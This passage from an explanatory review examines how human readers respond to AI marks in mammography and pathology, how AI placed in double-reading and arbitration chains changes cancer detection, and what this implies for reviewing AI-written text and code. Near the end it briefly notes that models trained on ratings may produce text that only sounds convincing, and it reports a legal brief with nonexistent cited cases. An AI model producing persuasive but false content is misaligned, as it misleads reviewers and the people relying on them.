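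A study from Nottingham has since used a real AI system and a proper baseline. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 English screening readers interpret 60 mammograms alone, then again six weeks later with AI. By design, the set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged. On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

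The AI's false alarms made readers less likely to recall the healthy women it had flagged, raising specificity for this group from 21% to 39%. The AI showed a suspicion score with each mark, and scores started at 10 out of 100, so a low-scoring mark could reassure readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose images had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when reading alone, but only two did after seeing the scores.

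Both changes mean fewer recalls, and every reader used the AI in the second round. If readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone by then, that could account for part of both results. The shift would have to be large to explain a drop of 32 percentage points.

Similar evidence comes from pathology. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI reduced their average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

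One common kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also counted how often the AI led experts to change their minds about whether an image met that threshold. This happened in 67 of 560 assessments; 29 of the changes were right and 38 were wrong. The AI made estimates more accurate on average but did slightly more harm than good at the threshold where they would affect a patient.

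Those 38 cases are 7% of all the assessments. The error could only occur when the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, so experts must have followed bad advice in more than 7% of the cases where it could mislead them. But some would have changed their minds without any advice, as happened in the control group of the skin biopsy trial. Rosbach and colleagues had no control group.

### The good advice that people turn down

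Experiments that study responses to wrong advice can't show how often people reject correct advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time if it was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

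In every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong in about 21, and the person was right and the AI wrong in about 13. People kept their wrong answer in about 14 of those 21 cases and gave up their right answer in about 3 of those 13. Keeping a wrong answer was therefore about five times as common as giving up a right one, mainly because people usually stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was right, and partly because the AI was right in more of the disagreements.

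Radiologists also seem to discount an AI's flags in everyday screening. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial of about 55,000 women in Stockholm, an AI read every mammogram alongside two radiologists. Clinicians recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone but 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone, according to the trade news site DOTmed. They recalled 57.2% of the women flagged by two radiologists, compared with 38.6% of those flagged by one radiologist and the AI.

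DOTmed reports that the AI identified cancer at a higher rate, so false alarms don't seem to justify giving it less attention. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' warning that this behaviour could reduce the benefit of AI in screening and lead people to underestimate it. English second readers, by contrast, became more likely to recall a woman when they could see that a colleague wanted to recall her.

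These results fit the Strasbourg study, where second readers dismissed correct marks only when the AI had made them. They don't contradict the Nottingham study, because a radiologist can be quick to dismiss an AI's marks and still search less carefully where it has marked nothing.

### Looking without seeing

People may also miss errors after a machine has checked because they pay less attention, even if they look for just as long. *Lean back or lean in?*, the Berlin study of people who check after a robot, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and bad soldering. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robotic arm had inspected the boards first and had marked the defects it found. (The robot only moved a webcam over some boards, and the researchers supplied the marks.)

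As in Cymek's letter search, participants saw each image through a small moving window. The robot marked every defect in the first three-quarters of the images, then missed 5 in the last quarter. Students who worked with it found an average of 3.3 of those 5, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image and spent about the same time on it, around 19 seconds at first and 11 with practice. They also reported trying about equally hard and feeling similarly responsible. Students who worked with the robot seem to have passed the window over the defects without noticing them. The researchers compare this with airline pilots who looked at a display of the autopilot's mode but didn't notice that the mode was wrong.

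The evidence is thin because it rests on one defect per person. The statistical test also seems to have been one-sided, checking only for a decline, and a two-sided test would probably not have given a significant result. The study doesn't show that robots are worse partners than people, because nobody worked with a human. In Cymek's letter search, second checkers with a supposed human partner did nearly as well as people working alone, but that task was different and much harder.

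Eye-tracking studies suggest that an AI's marks can also change where people look. In one mammography study, readers with AI spent longer on the suspicious areas, covered less of the breast and became more accurate, according to *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*. The narrower search is worthwhile when the AI marks the right places. When the Nottingham readers viewed cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain why they found so many fewer cancers, so much of the effect may come from how they interpreted what they saw.

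### Does it help to decide before seeing the AI's answer?

In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested one remedy by having some veterinary radiologists give a provisional answer on animal X-rays before seeing the AI's. These radiologists agreed with the AI less often than the others did, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first did not make them better at recognising good advice.

A recent study from Milan found that wrong AI ratings swayed radiologists about as often whether they saw them before or after making their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, first alone and later with AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. When radiologists saw a wrong rating first, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer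 to match it in 61 of 180 (33.9%).

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because some of the 65 radiologists' errors might have happened without the AI, whereas all 61 changes came after the radiologist had given the right answer. So deciding first may have protected them even less than it seems. With so few cases, though, the true difference could be about ten percentage points either way.

Filippo Pesapane, who led the study, still recommends forming a reading before opening the AI's output. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, he calls this the easiest protection against anchoring. His own results only weakly support that claim. The better reason is that it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought beforehand, which a department can use to find out when the AI helps and when it misleads.

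Such a record can't show why someone changed their mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their ratings. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only how confident they were, trust in the AI was the main reason. The changes based on trust may just be deference rather than a response to new evidence from the image.

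Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decide any disagreement without seeing either answer. When the AI was right in a disagreement, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who received its advice directly. But the second person rejected the AI's wrong answers 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received the advice. At these rates, the arrangement gives better results when the AI is right in about half or more of the disagreements.

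Having a second person settle disagreements between the first person and the AI was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The second person had to judge 22% to 49% of the cases. Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement using answers from people who had worked alone, so no tie-breaker knew they were settling a disagreement. In practice, tie-breakers might guess, and become more cautious or more inclined to back the human.

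### What tips people towards trust or suspicion?

The frequency of errors probably matters a great deal, and most of these experiments made errors far more common than they are in real life. Suppose the Strasbourg AI read 1,000 breasts, 6 of them with cancer. It would mark about 5 of the 6, along with about 283 healthy ones. Only 1 of the roughly 712 unmarked breasts would have cancer. A second reader would soon learn, correctly, that nearly all the marks are false and nearly all the unmarked images are normal, and this would make her more likely to miss the cancers in both groups.

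Sorting could also shift readers' judgment. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that if an AI sorts mammograms into lists with higher and lower rates of cancer, radiologists will unknowingly change how readily they flag a woman.

People's first experience of a system may also have a lasting effect. The Strasbourg second readers received a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes, then practised on ten cases. The radiologists whom Dratsch and colleagues studied began with ten correct suggestions in a row, and the Berlin students saw 72 correctly marked defects before the robot missed any. The Strasbourg readers, who had been warned, were more critical than the other two groups. None of these experiments tested the effect of a warning separately, but giving one takes little effort and fits with the evidence that people check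 a reliable colleague's work less carefully.

Explanations might help too. In Milan, the share of the AI's wrong ratings that radiologists followed fell by about half, to 17.8% and 17.2%, when the AI also showed a heatmap of the areas behind its rating. But the heatmaps always came in the last round, after the radiologists had already seen the same mammograms twice.

Time pressure made the experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study rely on the AI somewhat more. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The weight they gave to the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it), averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without. Those made with the countdown were an average of 28 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19 points for the others, but with so few cases this difference could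 be chance.

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a reviewer who says she is sure of an answer may be sure only because the AI gave the same one.

Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on scans, some of which an AI had wrongly marked. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans clear without the AI's marks but only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 clear either way. The Nottingham readers had a median of 14 years' experience but still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed. An expert can look at a marked spot and recognise it as harmless, but she has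 no particular spot to check when the AI marks nothing.

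## What happens when AI takes one of the places in double reading?

The experiments on automation bias stop at one reader's decision. In a screening programme, a colleague or an arbitrator may still change that decision, so the effect of AI also depends on its position in the review chain. Researchers have tested four positions:

| What the AI does | How many people read each mammogram? | Who can dismiss an AI flag? |
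|---|---|---|
| Sorts cases and assists the reader | One for most women, two for those at highest risk | The reader who sees it |
| Replaces the second reader | One | Arbitrators |
| Acts as a third reader | Two | A panel |
| Acts as a safety net after a "normal" reading | Usually two | The reader who said "normal", or a separate review |

Researchers tested replacing a reader with software before modern AI. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012) reports on a British trial of 28,204 women, published in 2008. One reader with older detection software found almost as many cancers as two readers did (7.02 versus 7.06 per 1,000 women) but recalled more women (3.9% versus 3.4%).

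### AI sorts the cases and assists the reader

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either ordinary double reading or reading with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, The Lancet, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores.

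| | Reading with AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers over two years, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates in the first row come from a systematic review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which also reports that radiologists did 44% less screen reading in the AI group. This means that roughly nine in ten examinations had only one reader.

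The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ranged from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if no fewer appear between screenings. Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, yet only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared in the next two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms in that time. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, and others may be overdiagnosed. If the interval cancer rate hadn't fallen at all, the extra detection would still have raised sensitivity from 74% to about 78%. In the Dutch months with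 blinded second readers, the fall in interval cancers was much closer to the rise in detection.

Some evidence suggests that the extra detection helped. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59), although Gommers and colleagues report these differences only descriptively. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, most of the additional cancers found at screening were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in this way.

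MASAI's radiologists could see the AI's output while they read, and the trial's designers wanted the output to influence them. They hoped for a "beneficial bias", in which low scores would prevent false alarms and high scores would prevent misses. The results are evidence against a rule that reviewers must always be blinded to the AI's output. They are compatible with the Nottingham experiment, where AI made readers miss more cancers, because that experiment deliberately used cases the AI had got wrong. In ordinary screening the AI is right far more often, so its help can outweigh the harm.

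But the trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had. It had no group in which the AI sorted cases but radiologists couldn't see its marks, so the marks may have helped, or the programme may have done well despite them. The trial also doesn't show whether one radiologist should see another's answer.

MASAI comes close to the missing experiment on lone readers. For most women in the AI group, only one radiologist read the images, presumably knowing that no colleague would look at them afterwards, and detection was no worse. How that radiologist would have done without AI is unknown.

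### AI replaces the second reader

Double reading in England includes arbitration, but most earlier studies of AI had only simulated arbitrators' decisions. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used real arbitrators in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They took old mammograms from two London centres, kept the first reader's original decision, and replaced the second reader with Google's AI. The study included 45,602 women after exclusions.

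Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, some with two human opinions and others with one human opinion and one from the AI. Their decisions did not affect any patients. They looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms before seeing either opinion. In cases with an AI opinion, they then saw the first reader's notes and the AI's marks together.

The researchers knew which women were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months, including interval cancers and those found at the next routine screening three years later. The table shows the share of women that at least one reader flagged before arbitration and the share that the arbitrators would have recalled.

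| | Two human readers, before → after arbitration | One reader and AI, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Cancers found at the next screening (235) | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
| Women without cancer | 8.7% → 3.5% | 11.8% → 3.2% |

Before arbitration, one reader paired with AI had flagged 17% more of all these cancers than the two human readers. After arbitration, the advantage was 2.5%, small enough to be due to chance. The AI therefore did no measurable harm as a second reader, but most of the early detection it seemed to offer disappeared.

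The first row also shows how much arbitrators vary. It includes only women whom the original system had recalled. The arbitrators in the study were given the same two human readers' opinions and dismissed 26 of the 352 women.

A companion study illustrates why it matters whether detection is measured before or after arbitration. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the same AI on 115,973 women from five services, including the two London centres. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader, and flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing a reader with the AI would increase detection by 17.7% before arbitration. In the other study, arbitrators cancelled a gain of almost exactly that size.

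AI has also worked as one of the two readers in live screening. In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with a margin of error from no difference to 9% more, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

### Were the arbitrators wrong to overrule the AI?

Warren and colleagues identified 93 women with cancer whom the AI had flagged but the arbitrators would not have recalled. The original readers had found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening. The 13 are the arbitrators' clearest errors, because doctors confirmed those cancers at the time.

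The other 80 are harder to judge. Experts had marked where the cancer was, or where it later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of the 84, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who saw harmless tissue at such a mark was right about that tissue, and a recall might have found the cancer only by luck. In 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and in 20 it had marked other areas as well. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had located one but not another.

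Even a correctly placed mark doesn't prove that the arbitrators could have seen a cancer, because the experts who drew the locations of the later cancers worked backwards from images taken at diagnosis, when the tumours were easier to see.

The arbitrators also spared many healthy women a recall by dismissing 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. Recalling these women along with the 93 who had cancer would have meant about 26 recalls for each woman diagnosed with cancer, or about 45 if only correctly placed marks led to a diagnosis. The arbitrators actually recalled five or six women per cancer, so overruling most of the AI's flags was a reasonable policy.

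But the arbitrators were not good at choosing which flags to overrule. They recognised most of the cancers that the original readers had found, but for cancers that surfaced later, they could barely tell the AI's correct flags from its false alarms. Based on its published sensitivity, the AI had flagged about 105 of these later cancers. The arbitrators dismissed 80 of them, or roughly three-quarters, and they dismissed 74% of the false alarms.

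One reason may be that the AI analysed only the current mammogram, while arbitrators could also check whether a suspicious spot had changed since the last one. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with an AI opinion. An unchanged spot is usually a good reason not to recall the woman, but some cancers grow slowly enough to look unchanged.

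Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. At first screenings, when there is no earlier image to compare, the AI flagged fewer women than the first reader (7.1% versus 11.8%) and found slightly more cancers. At later screenings, it flagged more women than the human readers.

The AI also gave arbitrators little help in weighing its marks, because it showed boxes without a confidence score or a reason. The 93 women had an average of 1.27 wrongly placed boxes each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. These wrong boxes may have made the correct ones less convincing.

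Distrust of machines could have contributed, as it may have in the Strasbourg experiment. Only one of the 22 arbitrators had used AI before, and they always knew which opinion was the AI's. The ScreenTrustCAD panels also recalled few of the women flagged by AI alone, but AuntMinnie reports that the researchers gave another possible explanation, which is that these images may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. To test whether distrust plays a part, researchers could show one group of arbitrators the AI's marks labelled as a colleague's and another group the same marks labelled as the AI's.

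### AI as a third reader

Adding AI as a third reader, while keeping both humans, avoids the risk of missing a cancer that only the second person would have caught. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, did this with 15,356 women in a German screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged a woman, both radiologists and a senior colleague discussed her case with the AI's result in view.

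The programme found 115 cancers, 10 of which only the AI had flagged. That is 9.5% more than the two radiologists found, about what a second human reader adds to the first. But adding the AI also increased the number of cases for the panel from 1,403 to 2,264 and the number of recalls from 689 to 838. That is about 15 extra recalls for each extra cancer, twice as many as with the second reader in the Dutch series.

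The extra cancers were also among the less dangerous ones. Nine of the 10 were invasive, all of a type that tends to grow slowly. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, including four of an aggressive type called triple-negative. These numbers are too small to show that AI is generally worse at finding aggressive cancers, and the MASAI results suggest the opposite. The radiologists and the AI did miss different cancers in this group.

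Lehnen and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists. The AI and the remaining radiologist would have found 110 or 111 of the 115 cancers, compared with 105 for the two radiologists. Replacing a radiologist would therefore have kept about half of the gain from adding the AI as a third reader. This estimate assumes that the panel would have reached the same decisions, and the study had no follow-up to show how many cancers the panel dismissed.

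### AI as a safety net after a "normal" reading

An AI third reader sends every case it flags to the panel. An AI safety net alerts people only after they have decided that nothing is wrong, so it can't distract them during the first look.

The largest test is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). Radiologists read the mammogram first. If they called it normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area, and they had to change their decision or reject the alert.

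The AI found 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert among the 260,739 women in the AI group. Radiologists had already flagged many of these, so the alert appeared for only 2,233. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The accepted alerts were unusually accurate, with fewer than three recalls for each cancer diagnosed.

The claim by Eisemann and colleagues that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers is probably too strong. Each woman had two readers, and for most women in the AI group only one reader used the AI, so the other may have spotted some of these cancers unaided.

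The detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group, 17.6% higher than the 5.7 per 1,000 in the control group. However, radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination. Some used it for examinations it had already tagged as normal, then switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. The researchers corrected for this statistically, and several checks gave similar results, but the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. More than half of the extra cancers were DCIS, so overdiagnosis is again a concern.

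Radiologists in PRAIM were also only partly blinded to the AI's output. They saw its alerts only after making their own decision, but they could see its "normal" tags from the start. They spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with this tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. They may have been saving their attention for harder cases, or the tag may have made them careless. Follow-up for interval cancers will help to show which explanation is right.

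A service in north-east Scotland used AI as a safety net one step later, after double reading and any arbitration. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report that the AI flagged 1,345 of 10,889 women whom the ordinary process had not recalled. Arbitrators reviewed each case again and recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. This increased the number of cancers found by about 10%.

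Human arbitrators had already considered four of those 11 women and decided against recall, so the AI's flag gave the service a second chance to correct its arbitrators' mistakes as well as its readers' misses. Most of the extra reviews (63%) took no more than 30 seconds. Reviewers most often dismissed a flag because nothing had changed since the previous mammogram, a consideration that also seems to have misled some of the London arbitrators. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project with a similar design, which found 0.7 to 1.6 extra cancers per 1,000 women.

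### How much work does AI save?

Replacing one of the two readers with AI halves the number of human readings but increases disagreements. In the London study, arbitrations rose by 53%, from 3,449 to 5,283. Most of the increase came from the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, where arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. The other centre already arbitrated every recall, so its arbitrations rose by only 22%.

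An arbitration takes much longer than a reading. Warren and colleagues assumed that it takes five times as long and put the overall saving in reading time at 40%. But their published counts give about 34% on that assumption, close to the 32% that Kelly and colleagues calculated in the same way for all five services. In some services radiographers read mammograms but don't arbitrate, so AI would reduce their work but add to the work of more senior staff.

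The amount of arbitration depends heavily on the AI's threshold for flagging a woman, and a threshold set on old images may not suit new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the AI at 12 London sites in 2023 without letting it affect care. With a threshold set on 2016 data, it flagged 11% to 12% of women, more than twice as many as the first readers did. After about two weeks they raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% at one service and 10% at the other. A service that had planned around the original estimate would have had far more arbitrations than it expected.

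AI adds work when it is used only as an extra check. In Scotland, the safety net increased the reading workload by about 6% and recalls by 11%. De Vries and colleagues simulated keeping the safety net at the end while also having the AI replace the second reader, but only when it agreed with the first that the woman was healthy. They estimate that this would keep the 10% gain in cancers detected and reduce human reading by up to 31%, with slightly fewer recalls. They assumed that people would read in the same way under the new arrangement.

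PRAIM suggests that radiologists would have had 57% less reading to do if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. In the AI group, this would have meant missing 20 cancers that people found among nearly 155,000 such examinations.

Britain is about to test AI in screening on a much larger scale, in a trial called EDITH. BriefTea's *Cambridge trials AI as second reader for NHS breast screening*, a summary of a BBC report, says the trial will invite nearly 700,000 women. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

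### Where is a catch lost?

A cancer can slip through because nobody flags it, because a reader rejects the AI's flag without anyone else looking, or because arbitrators dismiss it. The London study makes it possible to separate the first of these from the last. This table follows the 371 cancers that surfaced after the original screening:

| | Two human readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
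| Nobody flagged the woman | 86% | 67% |
| Someone flagged her, but arbitrators dismissed her | 8% | 25% |
| Arbitrators recalled her | 6% | 8% |

With two human readers, nearly all the lost cancers were lost at reading, though many were probably invisible at the time. Replacing the second reader with AI cut the losses at reading by about a fifth, but nearly all of the extra cancers it flagged were then lost at arbitration. Someone who saw only the final recalls might therefore conclude that the AI had found nothing new.

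In PRAIM, the radiologist who had judged a mammogram normal also decided whether to accept the AI's alert about it. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and a rejected alert went to the panel only if the other reader had concerns. Nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer. The Scottish service sent such cases to arbitrators, which takes more work but doesn't leave the decision to the reader who may have made the mistake. MASAI's lone readers could also dismiss the AI's marks, and its published results don't show how often they were wrong to do so.

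The best step to improve depends on where the chain loses cancers. A more sensitive AI would help a programme in which the AI fails to flag most of the visible cancers. It would help the London centres much less, because arbitrators there already dismissed three-quarters of the AI's correct flags on cancers diagnosed later, and they would have even more flags to sort through. Warren and colleagues suggest letting the AI compare earlier images, showing its confidence in each mark, and telling readers which of its past flags turned out to be cancer. All three would help arbitrators decide which flags to trust.

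## How far do the findings carry over to AI-written text, code and decisions?

Any review chain can suffer when reviewers copy each other, make little effort or miss the same errors, but how much it suffers depends on the work. A radiologist who looks at one mammogram for under a minute and decides whether to recall the woman has a very different job from a team leader who reads a three-page letter written by an AI system.

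### How the work differs

The table lists five typical differences between breast screening and the review of AI output, and how each is likely to affect reviewers. The last three columns are inferences from the experiments in other fields, not measurements of AI review.

| Breast screening | Review of AI output | Anchoring | Low effort | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, yes or no | A long, fluent document | More likely | More likely | More likely |
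| Cancer is rare | Errors are often common, but become rarer as models improve | Less likely while errors are common | Less likely while errors are common | Unclear |
| The truth often comes out | The truth often stays hidden | More likely | More likely | Harder to discover |
| A trained reader can keep up | AI can write faster than people can read | More likely | More likely | Unclear |
| The reviewer could have read the case first | The reviewer may be unable to do the work | More likely | Unclear | More likely |

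Unlike a mammogram, an AI's draft already proposes an answer. The insurer can hide the claims handler's approval from the team leader, but both still start from the AI's wording and may be drawn to the same wrong conclusion. Their agreement is also harder to interpret when the draft is long. Two people who sign off a 20-page report may each have read different parts carefully, and their signatures don't show which. Both may also miss an omission, such as a doctor's letter that supports the claim, because nothing in the draft will look wrong.

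With text, a reviewer can correct a wrong sentence without rejecting the whole document, which should reduce the need for arbitrators.

Fewer than one in a hundred screened women has cancer, whereas about a third of the citations were wrong in one legal brief described below. Frequent errors should keep reviewers suspicious. But the Berlin experiments suggest that people check less carefully when a partner is nearly always right, so reviewers may become less careful as AI systems improve and the remaining errors become harder to find.

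Biopsies and interval cancers reveal many of a screening programme's mistakes, but a claimant who is wrongly refused may give up without the insurer discovering the mistake. Unless the insurer plants errors, it lacks the known answers it needs to give reviewers the individual feedback that helped keep people careful in experiments. Code is a partial exception because failed tests and crashes reveal some faults, although a security flaw can stay hidden for years.

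People who review AI outputs don't necessarily handle more items than breast-screening readers in England, who each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. But AI can produce documents faster than anyone can read them, and people may leave the reviewing to AI, as already happens in some software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, in projects that received them from both people and AI agents. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those, the only reviewers were AI agents.

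These figures imply that people left a recorded review on about 30% of the agents' changes. Others may have looked without leaving a comment. Agents were also the only reviewers for 53% of the reviewed changes that people had written, so a lack of interest in AI's work doesn't fully explain the low rate of human review.

Finally, every mammogram reader is qualified to do the first reading, but people often use AI for work they can't do themselves. A manager who can't read code has no answer of her own to compare with the AI's, so she is likely to defer to it, as inexperienced radiologists did when they saw a wrong rating. Adding another manager who can't read code would help little. But checking sometimes takes less skill than writing. For example, anyone with access to a legal database can find out whether a case cited by an AI exists.

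### Is it more like auditing?

For AI-written prose, audit review is a better guide than mammography. The reviewing partner and the insurer's team leader both read an argument for a conclusion and the evidence its writer selected, so hiding the conclusion from them would not remove the writer's influence.

Audit review is an imperfect comparison for the review of AI output. A junior auditor may shape his memo to persuade his manager, but she can ask him what he left out, and he may remember. An AI system has no career to protect, but developers often train models on people's ratings, which could reward text that only sounds convincing. A reviewer who asks the AI what it omitted may get a useful list or an answer that only sounds plausible.

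The insurer can also redo the work, which an audit firm usually can't. A second audit would take weeks, but deciding a simple claim from the file might take 20 minutes. The team leader could decide a sample of claims herself before opening the AI's letters. She would then be much like a blinded second radiologist, so the evidence from screening would apply to her more directly.

That evidence is also more useful when the AI's output is itself a short answer, such as a label on a photograph or a decision to block a payment. An organisation can easily hide such an answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. Code falls between these cases, because a reviewer reads the AI's work but can also run it to see what it does.

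### What happens when people review a language model's work?

A search found no experiments in which two people review a language model's output one after the other. The closest match was *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages with characteristics of the writer, such as being vegetarian. Annotators recorded their own labels before seeing the model's. An expert then reviewed a set of cases chosen mainly for disagreements.

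The model had correctly labelled some examples that the annotators had overlooked. But an expert who sees mainly disagreements is unlikely to find errors that the annotators and the model both made, just as arbitrators in breast screening rarely see cancers that both readers missed. The project also didn't test how much the expert's review added.

Other studies of labelling have looked at single reviewers or two people working in parallel. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers anchored on a model's suggestions in a deliberately ambiguous task. It suggests that experts might be less susceptible, but didn't test them.

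In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked a model's emotion labels for 40 texts. They agreed with each other, and with the model, 70% to 80% of the time. When they later labelled texts without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. The researchers then went back to showing them the model's labels for another 160 texts.

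That may have been a sensible saving, but two people and 40 texts are too few to rule out substantial anchoring. The labels could also have raised agreement by leading both annotators to the same mistakes.

Programmers seem to respond to an AI's comments much as radiologists respond to its marks. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code unaided, starting from a review by GPT-4, or starting from a review that the researchers wrote to cover every major problem and presented as the AI's. The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. They also concentrated on the places the review mentioned, and so may have overlooked problems elsewhere. Starting from an AI review didn't save time and did little to help them find the most serious faults.

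GPT-4 is now an old model, and a better one would raise more of the right issues. The narrowing of attention could remain, since it came from starting with a review. Yet developers may prefer to start with one. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) compared two tools at a Swedish company, one that showed the AI's review at the start and one that answered questions on request. Developers mostly preferred to see the review first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

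Knowing that an AI wrote something doesn't seem to make people careless. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 participants reviewed code with or without a label attributing it to a language model, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They spent longer on the labelled code but examined it about as thoroughly as the unlabelled code. But volunteers in a laboratory may be more careful than staff with a queue of changes to approve.

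Records from real projects also show people spending more effort on AI-written code. In the 278,790 review conversations analyzed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of review when an AI had written the code. More rounds could mean closer scrutiny, worse code or more misunderstandings. Some of the extra rounds may also happen because people use reviews to give an agent further work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on changes that people had written.

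None of these studies measured how many more errors a second person would have caught, and none involved legal or medical drafts. For now, the closest evidence on review by several people in turn comes from cases in which it failed.

### A brief that passed between two law firms

In April 2025, two law firms representing a woman suing her insurer filed a ten-page brief. About nine of its 27 legal citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The sanctions order in *Lacey v. State Farm*, C.D. Cal. (2025), and the lawyers' sworn statements attached to it show how this happened.

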